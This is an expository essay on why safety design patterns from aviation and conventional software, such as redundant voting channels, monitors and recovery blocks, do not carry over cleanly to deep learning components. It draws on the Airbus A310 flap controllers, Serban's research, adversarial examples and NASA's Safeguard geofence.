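# Why safety design patterns from conventional software do not carry over to deep learning components

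## What safety design patterns are and what they take for granted

A safety design pattern is a reusable arrangement of components that keeps a system safe when one of them goes wrong. Aircraft, railways and nuclear plants depend on a fairly small set of these patterns, such as three redundant channels that vote on the output, a second program written by a different team, or a monitor that can shut down the main controller. Engineers developed them for electronic hardware and for conventional software, which follows rules that people wrote. Engineers now also build systems around deep learning components, whose behaviour comes from a neural network trained on data, and the obvious approach is to apply the same patterns to them. Whether this works depends on why the patterns worked for hardware and conventional software.

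### Faults, failures and safe states

Safety engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a wrong sign in a line of code. When the system executes the defective part, the fault can cause an error, which is a wrong value in the system's internal state. An uncorrected error can lead to a failure, in which the system's external behaviour departs from what is required. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, classify methods for building dependable systems by which of these stages they address. Fault avoidance prevents defects, and fault tolerance catches errors before they become failures. Failure management makes the remaining failures more likely to be harmless, as when a failed train comes to a halt.

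The halted train is in a safe state, a condition that a system can enter after a failure without causing harm. Red is the safe state for railway signals. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports that Swedish State Railways ran two different programs for signal control in the Gothenburg area, and the lights went red whenever the results differed. Other systems have to keep working after a failure. *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019) calls a design fail-silent if the failed component drops out of service, and fail-operational if the original function continues.

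Faults also differ in their cause, and the cause determines which patterns help. Hardware faults caused by ageing or radiation are random, while mistakes in a specification, design or program are systematic. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Simcox, 1988), a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, points out that software does not wear out and that a software fault is either present or not. A second copy of a program therefore contains every fault of the first.

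Identifying a failure requires a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check an output against. Simcox concedes that the chain from fault to failure raises the question of where an authoritative specification comes from, and then assumes that one exists. That assumption was reasonable for a flap controller in the 1980s.

A system is assured if evidence and argument justify a stated bound on its failures. How much evidence a component needs depends on its assurance level, which is the degree of rigour a standard requires. The level is set by how much harm the component's failure can do. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Aviation uses letters, with A the strictest. Airbus (2005) lists the computers of its fly-by-wire aircraft, which carry the pilot's commands electronically, under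 level A.

### The classic patterns

The word "pattern" comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, who described good designs for buildings and towns by stating a context, a problem and a solution. *Design Patterns for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Armoush, 2010) describes fifteen safety arrangements in the same way, most of them long in use, and adds each one's effect on safety, reliability, cost, ease of modification and execution time. *Building a safety architecture pattern system* (Preschern et al., 2013) revises the existing patterns and organises them into a connected system. It also gives each pattern a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a graphical way of laying out a safety argument, so that a designer who picks a pattern also gets the outline of a case for its safety.

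Triple redundancy is the simplest to picture. Three identical channels, each running from sensor through computation to command, do the same job in parallel. A voter passes on the output on which at least two of them agree. Since real outputs may differ slightly, the designer can set a tolerance δ and treat two outputs A and B as equal when |A − B| < δ. If each channel works with probability R, the channels fail independently and the voter never fails, then the whole works with probability

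3R² − 2R³.

With R = 0.9 this comes to 0.972, so the chance of failure drops from 10% to 2.8%. Below R = 0.5, three channels are less reliable than one. The pattern handles only random faults. If all three channels contain the same design mistake, they all produce the same wrong value, and the system carries on with invalid data.

N-version programming extends majority voting to software faults. Separate teams write N programs from one specification, preferably with different algorithms, languages and compilers, and the voter takes the majority output. The reliability formula is the same as for hardware. Armoush states that it assumes the versions fail statistically independently and with equal probability, and that the voter has no faults. The formula leaves out common-mode failure, in which several redundant components fail on the same input.

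The effect of two faulty versions depends on the output space, the set of all outputs a component can give. If it is large, the two will seldom give the same wrong value, so the voter finds no majority and the system can go to its safe state. But if the only possible outputs are yes and no, two wrong versions always agree and outvote the correct one.

A monitor checks the channel that does the main job instead of doing that job itself. In what Armoush calls the monitor-actuator pattern, a working channel drives the machinery while a second, simpler channel receives the same command, reads its own sensors and compares what should be happening with what is. If the two don't match, the monitor sends a shutdown signal and the working channel enters its safe state. The system fails as often as before, but more of its failures are safe. The share of unsafe failures that the monitor removes equals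 the probability that the monitor is working multiplied by its coverage, which is the probability that it detects a given failure. If these are 99% and 90%, the monitor removes about 89% of unsafe failures. A failed monitor causes no visible change, because the working channel continues as usual, so designers have to build in regular tests of the monitor.

The range check (Armoush's "sanity check") is a cheaper related pattern that uses coarse sensors and tests only whether the result is roughly where it should be. This is enough when safety doesn't depend on fine control. A watchdog checks only timing. The working channel must send it signals at set intervals or in a set order, and if a signal is late, the watchdog resets the channel or shuts it down. A program stuck in a loop can keep sending signals while doing nothing useful, so some designs require a changing key with each one. Even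 then, a program that produces wrong values on time will pass the check, and engineers rarely use a watchdog as the only protection.

A system that cannot shut down when something fails needs a backup channel. A fault detector compares the primary channel with a secondary one and switches over when the primary fails. The secondary may run all the time, sit idle or stay off until needed. Identical channels protect against random faults, and differently designed ones also protect against systematic faults. When the two channels disagree, it is hard to tell which one is faulty. If the detector identifies the faulty channel with probability C, a pair of differently designed channels removes a share R(2C − 1) of the failures. At C = 0.5, the detector is guessing at random and the expensive second channel removes no failures.

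The software form of a backup is the recovery block. The system saves its state, runs a primary program and puts the result through an acceptance test. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state and runs an alternate. For radar tracking, Simcox suggests a full Kalman filter (a statistical estimator of position and speed) as the primary, then a simpler filter, then dead reckoning. The Simplex architecture is similar. It pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple proven one and uses a monitor to switch between them. A recovery block depends on its acceptance test. If the test misjudges results with probability q, a recovery block with one alternate still fails with probability q² when both programs are flawless. Good tests have also proved hard to write. In a design study for London's air traffic control centre, many were little more than checks on the type of the data.

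A backup can reveal a fault while it is still on standby. The Space Shuttle carried four main computers with identical software and a fifth with software from a separate team, which monitored the other four's data traffic to stay ready. Twenty minutes before a scheduled launch in 1981, the fifth computer detected data requests at an unexpected point in the cycle, and the launch was stopped. The cause was a fault, shared by all four main computers, in how their software set its clocks at start-up.

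### The flaps and slats of the Airbus A310

Flaps and slats are movable surfaces on the rear and front edges of a wing that pilots extend for take-off and landing. On the Airbus A310, certified in 1983, two computers controlled them. Each computer had one half for the flaps and one for the slats, and each half drove its own hydraulic motor, which moved the surfaces on both wings. Each half contained two lanes that did the same computation, one on an Intel 8085 processor and the other on a Motorola 6800. Separate teams designed the programs for the two lanes, using different host computers. A central committee settled questions about the common requirements and checked that the teams chose different solutions.

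Suppose the pilot selects a new setting, and a fault in one program makes that lane compute a wrong command. A hardware AND function ahead of the motor lets a command through only if both lanes give it, so the faulty lane cannot move the surfaces alone. The system also compares the two outputs continuously. If they differ by more than a set threshold for longer than a preset delay, the control system disconnects, and brakes then hold the surfaces where they are. The crew learns that the system has failed and follows backup procedures to fly and land the aircraft.

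This is a two-out-of-two vote, meaning that both lanes must agree. If each lane goes wrong with probability 0.01 on a given demand, independently of the other, both are right 98.01% of the time. Exactly one is wrong in 1.98% of cases, and the surfaces stop. Both are wrong in the remaining 0.01%, which does harm only if they are wrong in the same way. Compared with a single lane, adding the second makes stoppages about twice as common and dangerous movement at least a hundred times rarer.

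That was the right trade for flaps. The designers grouped three dangerous events: surfaces extending without a command, surfaces extending unevenly on the two wings, and surfaces failing with no warning to the crew. These had to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. Failure with a warning was allowed to happen more often.

### Six conditions

The A310 arrangement worked because six things were true of it. None of them is a law of nature.

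1. *Engineers can state what an acceptable output is, and check it.* The pilot's lever selects a position, sensors report the actual one, and the correct command follows from the two. A threshold on the difference is then a meaningful test. Not all conventional software is so obliging. Simcox recounts an experiment with sixteen student programs for managing parcel deliveries, in which no reliability model for N-version programming fitted the results, because a given set of inputs could have several different correct answers. Majority voting makes no sense there.

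2. *Redundant channels fail independently.* Different processors, teams and tools all served this end, and Simcox says plainly that the integrity of the system depended on it. So did part of the economic case. The developers believed that the second program had not raised the cost of development, partly because running the lanes against each other reduced the need to test individual modules. But two programs that share a mistake also agree in testing, and Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written programs on a million inputs, found joint failures substantially more often than independence would allow.

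3. *The monitor is simpler and better assured than what it checks.* An AND of two binary signals has four possible inputs, and an engineer can go through all of them. The A310 met this condition only at that point, however. The software in each lane also monitored the other lane, and there the monitor was about as complex as the thing it monitored. For that part of the design, independence had to carry the weight.

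4. *Failures show up while the system runs.* Disagreement between the lanes was the sign of trouble. The two processors ran asynchronously, so brief differences did not have to mean much, and the preset delay separated these from lasting ones. Had both lanes computed the same wrong command, there would have been nothing to notice.

5. *There is a safe state or an adequate fallback.* An A310 can fly and land with its flaps and slats frozen. No aircraft can do so with every control surface frozen, and on the later A320, where computers also controlled roll and pitch, Airbus could not simply stop them. It used five computers of two types, each with two versions of the software inside, and kept computers on standby to take over from the one in control. A limited mechanical backup remained underneath.

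6. *The developers can show that the failure rate is low enough.* By May 1985 the A310 had flown 750,000 hours with no report of an erroneous movement of the surfaces. This is a good record, but it covers less than a thousandth of the billion hours in the target, so the rest of the case had to come from the structure of the system and the quality of the development work. For the A320, Simcox notes, the calculation that met the reliability target left out software failures altogether. Some other targets are milder: the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor had to fail no more than once in ten thousand demands, as the review *Modelling software design diversity* records.

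The classic patterns need these conditions to different degrees.

| Pattern | Acceptable output | Independent failures | Simple, assured checker | Failures visible at run time | Safe state or fallback | Failure rate to establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy with voting | Outputs comparable within a tolerance | Essential, for random faults | Yes, the voter | Through disagreement | Only when no majority exists | Each channel; voter |
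| N-version programming | Common specification; comparable outputs | Essential, for design faults | Yes, the voter | Through disagreement | Only when no majority exists | Each version; joint failures |
| Monitor beside a working channel | Yes | Between monitor and channel | Essential | Essential | Safe state essential | Monitor, and its coverage |
| Backup channel | Yes, to tell which channel is wrong | Between primary and backup | Yes, the fault detector | Essential | The backup is the fallback | Both channels; detector |
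| Watchdog | Timing only | Separate clock | Yes | Late or missing signals only | Safe state or reset | Watchdog, and its coverage |
| Range check | A rough range only | Separate sensors | Yes | Large deviations only | Safe state essential | Checker, and its coverage |

Designers often combine patterns, and the resulting design depends on the conditions of every pattern it uses. The A310 took its two diverse programs from N-version programming and its shutdown from the monitor pattern. It did not need a third program because it had a safe state. An aircraft function with no safe state would have needed more channels, and its designers would have had to make a stronger claim that the channels do not fail together.

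## How a deep learning component differs from earlier software

The two lanes of an A310 flap computer followed written rules, and engineers could compare each output with a correct command. Other safety-critical systems contain components that only estimate a quantity, and the classic patterns work for many of those too. In *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* (2019), Serban argues that before deep learning, safety-critical systems used either deterministic software or probabilistic components with limited input and output spaces. The input space is the set of all inputs a component can receive. Deep learning components are also probabilistic, but their input and output spaces are very large.

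### Three kinds of component

A deterministic controller computes its output from its inputs using written rules. The same inputs and stored values produce the same output, and an engineer who doubts a result can trace it back through the code.

A Kalman filter, the tracking method that Simcox suggested for radar, is a probabilistic component with small spaces. Suppose it tracks a single distance. In each cycle it predicts the new distance from the last estimate and an equation of motion, and it also computes the variance P of that prediction. A measurement then arrives from a sensor with known variance V, and the filter moves its estimate towards the measurement by the fraction

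K = P / (P + V).

If the prediction is 100 metres, the measurement is 105, P is 4 and V is 1, then K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 104 metres. The same variances also provide a range check. The gap between prediction and measurement should have a variance of P + V = 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2 metres, so a gap of 20 metres almost certainly means something is wrong. "Probabilistic" here refers to the noise model that engineers wrote down. The filter itself always gives the same estimate for the same readings.

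A battery-charge estimator is similar. It takes voltage, current and temperature and gives the charge as a percentage. Physics limits how fast that percentage can change. A 50 ampere-hour battery that supplies 100 amperes loses about 0.06 percentage points a second, so a simple check can reject an estimate that drops by five points in one second.

Numerical weights learned from data determine how a deep learning component behaves. An object detector takes an image and returns boxes around the objects, with a label and a confidence score for each. A language model takes text and returns text. An engineer cannot use equations of motion or laws of physics to work out which boxes or sentences are possible.

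Some components fall between these groups. A small neural network could estimate battery charge from the same three sensors. Its behaviour comes from training, but it has few possible inputs and physics limits its output, so for safety purposes it resembles the conventional estimator more than the object detector. A program that sorts lists follows written rules, but it accepts far more lists than anyone could test. Each of these components has some, but not all, of four properties that people often treat as one: randomness, large input and output spaces, the lack of a written specification, and opacity, meaning that people cannot tell from inspecting the component why it gives the output it does.

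| Component | Random | Input space | Written specification | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flap controller | No | Small | Yes | No |
| Kalman filter or battery estimator | No | Small | Yes, with a noise model | No |
| Sorting program | No | Very large | Yes | No |
| Small network for battery charge | No | Small | In part, from physics | Yes |
| Object detector | No, if weights and arithmetic are fixed | Very large | No | Yes |
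| Language model with sampling | Yes, unless the random draws are fixed too | Very large | No | Yes |

### Randomness is not the main difficulty

Once its weights are fixed, a neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, so an object detector given the same image produces the same bounding boxes and scores. Engineers nevertheless often name randomness first when describing how deep learning differs from earlier software. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and classical solutions essentially deterministic. That description fits training, which works from a sample of the possible data, much better than it fits the finished component.

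Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the last step in choosing each token is usually random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. The model gives these options scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2% by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable option. A sampling decoder uses a pseudo-random number generator to choose according to the probabilities, so it picks one of the other options about a third of the time. If the generator starts from the same seed, it produces the same numbers, and the model produces the same text.

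Deployed services are harder to make repeatable. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because the processor rounds intermediate results, a different order can change a token's score slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model chooses, and all the text after it may then differ. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) tested a program for running language models by sending it the same prompts 50 times under different batching conditions. In normal mode, one prompt produced 18 different outputs. In a deterministic mode, which keeps the order of additions fixed, every prompt produced only one output, but the model ran about 34% slower on average.

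That work built on a method from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which had obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs with a speed loss of about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Identical outputs take deliberate engineering because ordinary settings do not produce them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) lists several causes of variation that can remain even with sampling switched off, a fixed seed and one request at a time, including rounding and the scheduling of operations on the graphics processor.

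The deterministic mode does little for safety, though. LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility, where it helps because an engineer can replay a failure, but it does not make failures rarer. A deterministic detector that misses a pedestrian in a certain image will do so every time it receives that image, and three copies with a voter will all miss the pedestrian together. Random errors can even be easier to handle than repeatable ones, as triple redundancy showed with hardware.

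### How large the spaces are

Three 12-bit sensors, such as the battery estimator's, can each give 4,096 different readings, which makes 4,096³, or about 7 × 10¹⁰, possible combinations. A computer running a million tests a second can try them all in about 19 hours. An estimator that also uses earlier readings needs somewhat more care, but a Kalman filter condenses its whole history into a few stored numbers, which engineers can also analyse.

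A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each value has 256 possible levels, so there are 256^150,528, or about 10^362,500, possible images. There are fewer possible texts, but still too many to go through one by one. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^2,500 texts of 500 tokens. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that even 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences.

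The output spaces can be just as unwieldy. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, consider networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. With ten classes and a 224 × 224 image, such a network has 10^50,176 possible outputs. With text outputs, a small difference in wording can also have a large effect. In one of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, an agent writes a database query that selects either active customers or active and pending ones. The two queries differ by a few characters but return different sets of customers, so there is no obvious tolerance δ for a voter to use.

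Most of the 10^362,500 possible images look like television static, and no car camera will ever record them. But the images a camera might record are still too numerous to list, and nobody can say exactly which they are. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch point out that developers can describe a car's operating domain in terms of weather, road layout and traffic, but not down to the pixels.

Classic safety design patterns can work even when a program has an enormous input space. A sorting program has one, but engineers can easily check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. Where no such check exists, they can read the code, find the conditions that divide the inputs into groups, and test a few cases from each group and along its borders. Neither method works for an object detector. No written rule defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so there is no complete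 specification to check the output against, and the network's weights do not divide images into groups that a person can recognise. Engineers can only test a large sample of inputs and assume that the network treats similar inputs similarly.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. The network may label an image correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a person. The two images are close together in the input space by any ordinary measure, but an engineer who sees a correct output for one cannot be certain of the output for the other.

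One common explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Take a simplified network whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values of an image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let every weight have a magnitude of 0.01. An attacker changes each value by a single brightness level, 1/255, and always in the direction that raises the score of the wrong class. The score rises by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

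That is enough to overturn a lead of several points, although no person would notice a change of one level. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015. Close to a given image, real networks often behave roughly like a weighted sum, and the attacker can compute from the weights which way to push each value.

The calculation also implies that a network can have adversarial examples near almost every image and still make few mistakes on an ordinary drive, because random camera noise is very unlikely to produce the harmful combination. An attacker, however, can produce it deliberately. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that fails to stop because a specially designed patch in the scene makes its detector miss a stop sign. Even where attackers are not a concern, adversarial examples mean that engineers cannot infer from a correct result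 on one input that the network is correct on everything close to it.

Serban's doctoral thesis, *Designing Robust Autonomous Systems* (2022), reports that researchers had already broken most published defences against adversarial examples. The most effective defence was adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and add them to the training data, but it slowed training considerably and did not make networks completely robust. Researchers can score a network's robustness and, for some networks, prove that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged, but these scores and proofs apply only to the inputs they examine.

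Large changes also occur without an attacker. When electric scooters appeared in cities, many of the datasets used to train pedestrian and vehicle detectors contained none, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector to class their riders as pedestrians. This error matters because riders can travel at 20 kilometres an hour, much faster than pedestrians usually do. The arrival of scooters is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use.

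### Serban's argument

Serban treats this as a problem of software architecture and argues that designers should arrange the rest of the system to limit the effects of the uncertainty a network introduces, rather than wait for networks to become reliable. Serban sees three obstacles: finding patterns that suit components with large spaces, working out what safety each pattern provides, and choosing among patterns for a particular task. The paper also lists nine properties of deep learning components that make these tasks harder.

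Several of the nine follow from the size of the input space. Developers can test only a small part of it, formal verification (a mathematical proof that covers all inputs) is impossible or does not scale, and networks are sensitive to shifts in the data. Others come from opacity, since the models are complex and hard to interpret. Reviewers have little source code to check, because ready-made libraries provide most of the functionality, and few design steps in which to look for systematic faults. Explanations produced after the fact are of limited help because they may not match the rule that the network applies.

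The remaining three differences affect the patterns more directly. A deep learning component outputs a probability distribution over a very large set of outcomes, which in Serban's view makes range checks impossible. If developers train one network to map camera images directly to steering commands, there are no intermediate results to inspect, and fault detection is limited to something like a watchdog, which detects only whether the component is running. Finally, only neural networks are accurate enough for tasks such as object recognition, and they share the same weaknesses, so a designer has no suitable second method for a diverse channel.

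The list does not include sampling noise. The probabilistic output that Serban worries about is a set of scores, which a fully deterministic network also produces.

One of the three directions the paper sketches for architects is to delegate safety to other components. If a deep learning planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre, a separate executor with its own sensors can delay it or choose another path. The network then needs only simple protection, such as a watchdog, but the executor becomes more complex. Others have since built systems on this principle, including one that *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) tested on a pendulum and a rover. The scope of ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, includes using conventional safety functions to guard AI-controlled equipment.

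Another approach is to reject doubtful outputs. The system can wait until the network's confidence is high enough, or compare part of the output with something it can verify. Serban gives the example of a drone flying higher than any bird. If its detector reports a bird, an altimeter reading can show that the report is wrong, and the drone can discard it or enter a fail-safe mode. This is effectively a range check, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that range checks are impossible. The check works, but it catches only a few errors and depends on someone having thought of birds and altitude beforehand.

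For systems that cannot tolerate uncertainty, such as a spacecraft too far from Earth to wait for instructions, Serban suggests accepting only algorithms whose safety properties engineers can verify, even if those algorithms are less capable. Serban considers this almost impossible for complicated tasks, but later made some progress on planning in a thesis. In that work, Serban trained a network to steer an agent around obstacles on a grid, extracted a strategy from the network, and checked the strategy with a model checker, a program that examines every possible course of events. The guarantee applies to the extracted strategy, not necessarily to the network. The method also requires a known model of the problem, which rules out learning directly from raw images.

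The paper offers only directions. Serban writes in the conclusion that "No pattern is yet presented" and leaves adapting and testing existing patterns to future work.

### What the follow-up work found

Some of that future work appeared over the next three years. *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) proposed a way to compare architectures before building them. Its example is a driving system that detects objects, estimates depth and labels each pixel, then plans a manoeuvre. In one design, the first three tasks share a network that extracts features from the image, and in the other, each task has its own. For each component, the method models uncertainty from gaps in the training data and noise in the surroundings, then computes how likely that uncertainty is to reach the planner.

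Separating components is a familiar step in conventional design. When conditions for depth estimation were noisy, the probability of uncertain planning was about 10% lower for the design with separate networks. But it was higher for that design when the researchers assumed that noise would make depth estimation uncertain more than about 70% of the time.

In a later thesis, Serban extended the study to a classic pattern by adding a LIDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, beside the network that estimates depth from camera images, and putting a voter between them. Serban describes this as N-version programming and prefers it to alternatives because it needs no acceptance test. In the model, uncertain planning became less likely in both designs, and Serban concludes that patterns from safety-critical systems can help build robust systems with deep learning components.

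The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Serban had no LIDAR and took its uncertainty values from the literature. The model also gave LIDAR 90% of the weight in the vote, so a good part of the improvement follows from assuming a reliable second sensor. The study also measured uncertainty rather than error. It set the threshold for "high" uncertainty at the lowest value found for any mistake in the test data, so every mistake in that data counted as uncertain. The model does not account for a network that is wrong but shows low uncertainty, which can happen on the road.

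To find out what architects do in practice, Serban and Visser (2021) reviewed 42 articles, interviewed 10 practitioners and surveyed 48 software architects. Their paper, *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, lists twenty challenges with solutions for each. Several of the solutions have familiar names. To handle the uncertainty that machine learning brings into a system, architects use n-versioning, measure uncertainty while the system runs, and rely on interpretable models or human intervention. For components that fail silently, they use monitoring and alerts, n-versioning, and interpretable models.

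Serban and Visser use the names of classic patterns for looser practices. They count any use of several versions of a model as n-versioning, including what machine learning engineers call an ensemble. An ensemble does not need the separate teams that N-version programming requires, and its networks may have the same structure and be trained on the same data. One respondent could not use even an ensemble because of tight performance limits. Fewer than 5% of respondents managed uncertainty with self-adaptation, in which a running system reconfigures itself.

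Safety was not a main concern for the respondents. Scalability and hardware limits ranked high among the reasons for their design decisions, security and privacy ranked very low, and respondents did not treat robustness as critical. Most worked for technology companies, and none of the ten interviewees reported any regulatory restrictions, so the results describe ordinary commercial practice better than aviation or medicine. Serban and Visser hesitated to call their solutions patterns because the same challenges recurred but the solutions did not recur in the way that design patterns require. Two years after the call for new safety patterns, they catalogued smaller building blocks, which they call tactics.

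### A strong and a weak reading

Serban's paper is a short programme for research and does not set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Together with the differences described above, it comes to roughly this:

1. A classic pattern reduces risk by a predictable amount only if certain conditions hold, such as outputs that engineers can check and channels that fail independently.
2. For earlier components, engineers could show that the conditions held, because they had a written specification, readable code, or few enough inputs and outputs to examine.
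3. A deep learning component for a task such as object detection has none of these, and a test on one input does not settle what happens on its neighbours.
4. Engineers have no other established way to show that the conditions hold.

Therefore, engineers who put a classic pattern around such a component cannot claim the reduction in risk that the pattern used to provide.

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, since statistical testing, proofs about networks or better monitors might each provide what specifications and readable code once did. The third premise also has exceptions, such as the small battery network, for which a computer can test every input in a day.

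Some classic patterns can still be used with deep learning components, although some of Serban's wording suggests otherwise, such as calling range checks and diverse redundancy impossible. The altimeter reading can still rule out a bird, and LIDAR output can still contradict a camera's. The case for ruling out a pattern entirely is stronger when the pattern needs a general test of correctness, as the recovery block does. Developing such tests for deep learning components was outside the scope of the thesis.

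On the weak reading, designers can still use the patterns but no longer get the same safety credit for them, meaning the reduction in risk that an assessor will accept. In the earlier example, three channels are each wrong 10% of the time. If they answer a yes-or-no question and fail independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If nobody knows how their failures are related, the majority could be wrong anywhere from 0% to 15% of the time. It reaches 15% when the channels always fail in pairs and each of the three pairs fails together 5% of the time, which makes the voting system worse than a single channel. The designer may still install the voter, and it may well help, but the designer can no longer use the 2.8% figure in the safety case.

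The weak reading fits the evidence better, and it is closer to Serban's proposal to adapt existing patterns where possible and develop new ones where not. Even under this reading, if an assessor gives no credit for the second and third channels, the designer has to show that one network is safe enough by itself or find another part of the system that can support the safety claim.

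## Stating what an acceptable output is

On the A310, the position of the pilot's lever determined which flap command was correct. Every pattern that inspects outputs needs a similar rule for judging them. A range check needs limits, and an acceptance test needs a definition of a good result. A voter can work without a known correct output, but its designers still have to decide when two outputs count as the same, for instance by setting the tolerance δ. Engineers can write complete rules for some deep learning components and partial rules for others, but for a few tasks they can write almost none.

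### Training data as the specification

If a detector reports only whether a camera image contains a pedestrian, a range check would accept both of its possible outputs, yes and no. A useful rule would have to state which pixel values show a pedestrian, and nobody has written one. The pixels change with distance, lighting and clothing. A parked car may hide half the person, and a mannequin in a shop window can produce much the same pixels as a real person.

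*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) examines how far ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, applies to machine learning. One of its examples, a rule for identifying pedestrians, shows why acceptable outputs are hard to specify. The rule classes anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, as a pedestrian, which leaves out a person in a wheelchair. A program also can't apply the rule to an image until it has located the legs and arms, and nobody has a rule for identifying those from pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

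Developers therefore supply examples instead of rules. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify correct behaviour for a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. A written rule such as "the output must be in ascending order" covers every possible list, whereas a set of labelled images covers only those images. For other images, engineers have to assume a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples gets a response between their labels, but adversarial examples violate this assumption.

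The same examples can also fit more than one rule. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. If most of the bears in a set of photographs stand in snow, then "is a bear" and "stands in snow" give nearly the same answers on that set, and the data don't show which rule the developers meant. People who label images also leave out bounding boxes, draw them in the wrong place or choose the wrong class, so a network that reproduced their labels perfectly would still be wrong about what is on the road.

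Much of the usual safety work is impossible without a written specification. Salay and Czarnecki weighted the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 by how strongly the standard recommends each one. Without a specification, only about half of the methods remained usable, even assuming engineers could understand the implementation. Testing was limited far less when there was a specification but nobody could interpret the implementation. In that case, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, though only 26% of the verification methods did.

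The National Academies recommend specifying the data more carefully. Designers would divide the operating domain into scenarios and state how much data each one needs and how that data must vary, for example in the size, colour and speed of other vehicles. Error rates would have to be lower in scenarios where mistakes cause more harm. Teams could write these requirements independently and compare the results. These requirements should help developers build and test a better network, but they don't give a monitor anything to compare a particular output with while the car is moving.

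### Rules that cover part of the task

Salay and Czarnecki propose using a partial specification where a complete one is not possible. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each valid input. A partial one is a formal constraint that every correct pair of input and output must satisfy, but it may allow several outputs for the same input. Their example is the constraint that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall. If the car can measure distance, it can work out the height of a reported pedestrian and reject one that is 4 metres tall. The rule does not catch a post box labelled as a pedestrian. It also does not catch a pedestrian that the detector has missed, because there is no reported object to measure.

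An invariant is another kind of partial specification, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. For example, a detector that finds a pedestrian in an image should still find one when the whole image is shifted one pixel to the right. A system could test this during a drive, without knowing the right answer, by running the detector on both versions. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but matching answers may both be wrong.

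Designers can sometimes avoid having to specify a vague concept by choosing a stricter requirement. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that separating objects from empty space may be enough for avoiding obstacles, and they think engineers may be able to specify that task completely. A conventional program would then provide the safety function, and the network would only improve performance within the limits set by the program. However, the car would also have to avoid things it could safely drive over. It would also plan less well if it couldn't identify pedestrians, whose movements are harder to predict than those of objects that obey simple physical laws.

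### From airspace limits to free text

A drone that must stay within a permitted airspace is an easy case. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe Safeguard, a prototype from NASA Langley Research Center that enforces such limits. Before the flight, the operator loads a polygon that the drone must stay inside, its minimum and maximum altitudes, and any number of polygons that the drone must stay out of. During the flight, Safeguard uses a distance ε, the farthest the drone could still travel if its motors lost power. It issues a warning when the drone comes within ε multiplied by an adjustable factor ρ of a limit, and signals for the flight to end when the drone comes within ε. If ε is 40 metres and ρ is 1.5, the warning comes 60 metres from the limit and the motors stop at 40, so the drone comes down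 inside its airspace.

NASA built Safeguard with cheap commercial autopilots in mind, but the rule doesn't depend on how the autopilot chooses its course, so it would apply unchanged to a neural network. The check does need a reliable position. Satellite signals can reflect off surfaces or weaken, and the geofences on commercial drones typically share their sensors and processor with the autopilot, so a single failure can disable both. Safeguard therefore carries its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. With a good position and correct map data, the check is enough to keep the drone in its airspace, but it doesn't prevent a collision with a tree or another aircraft inside that airspace.

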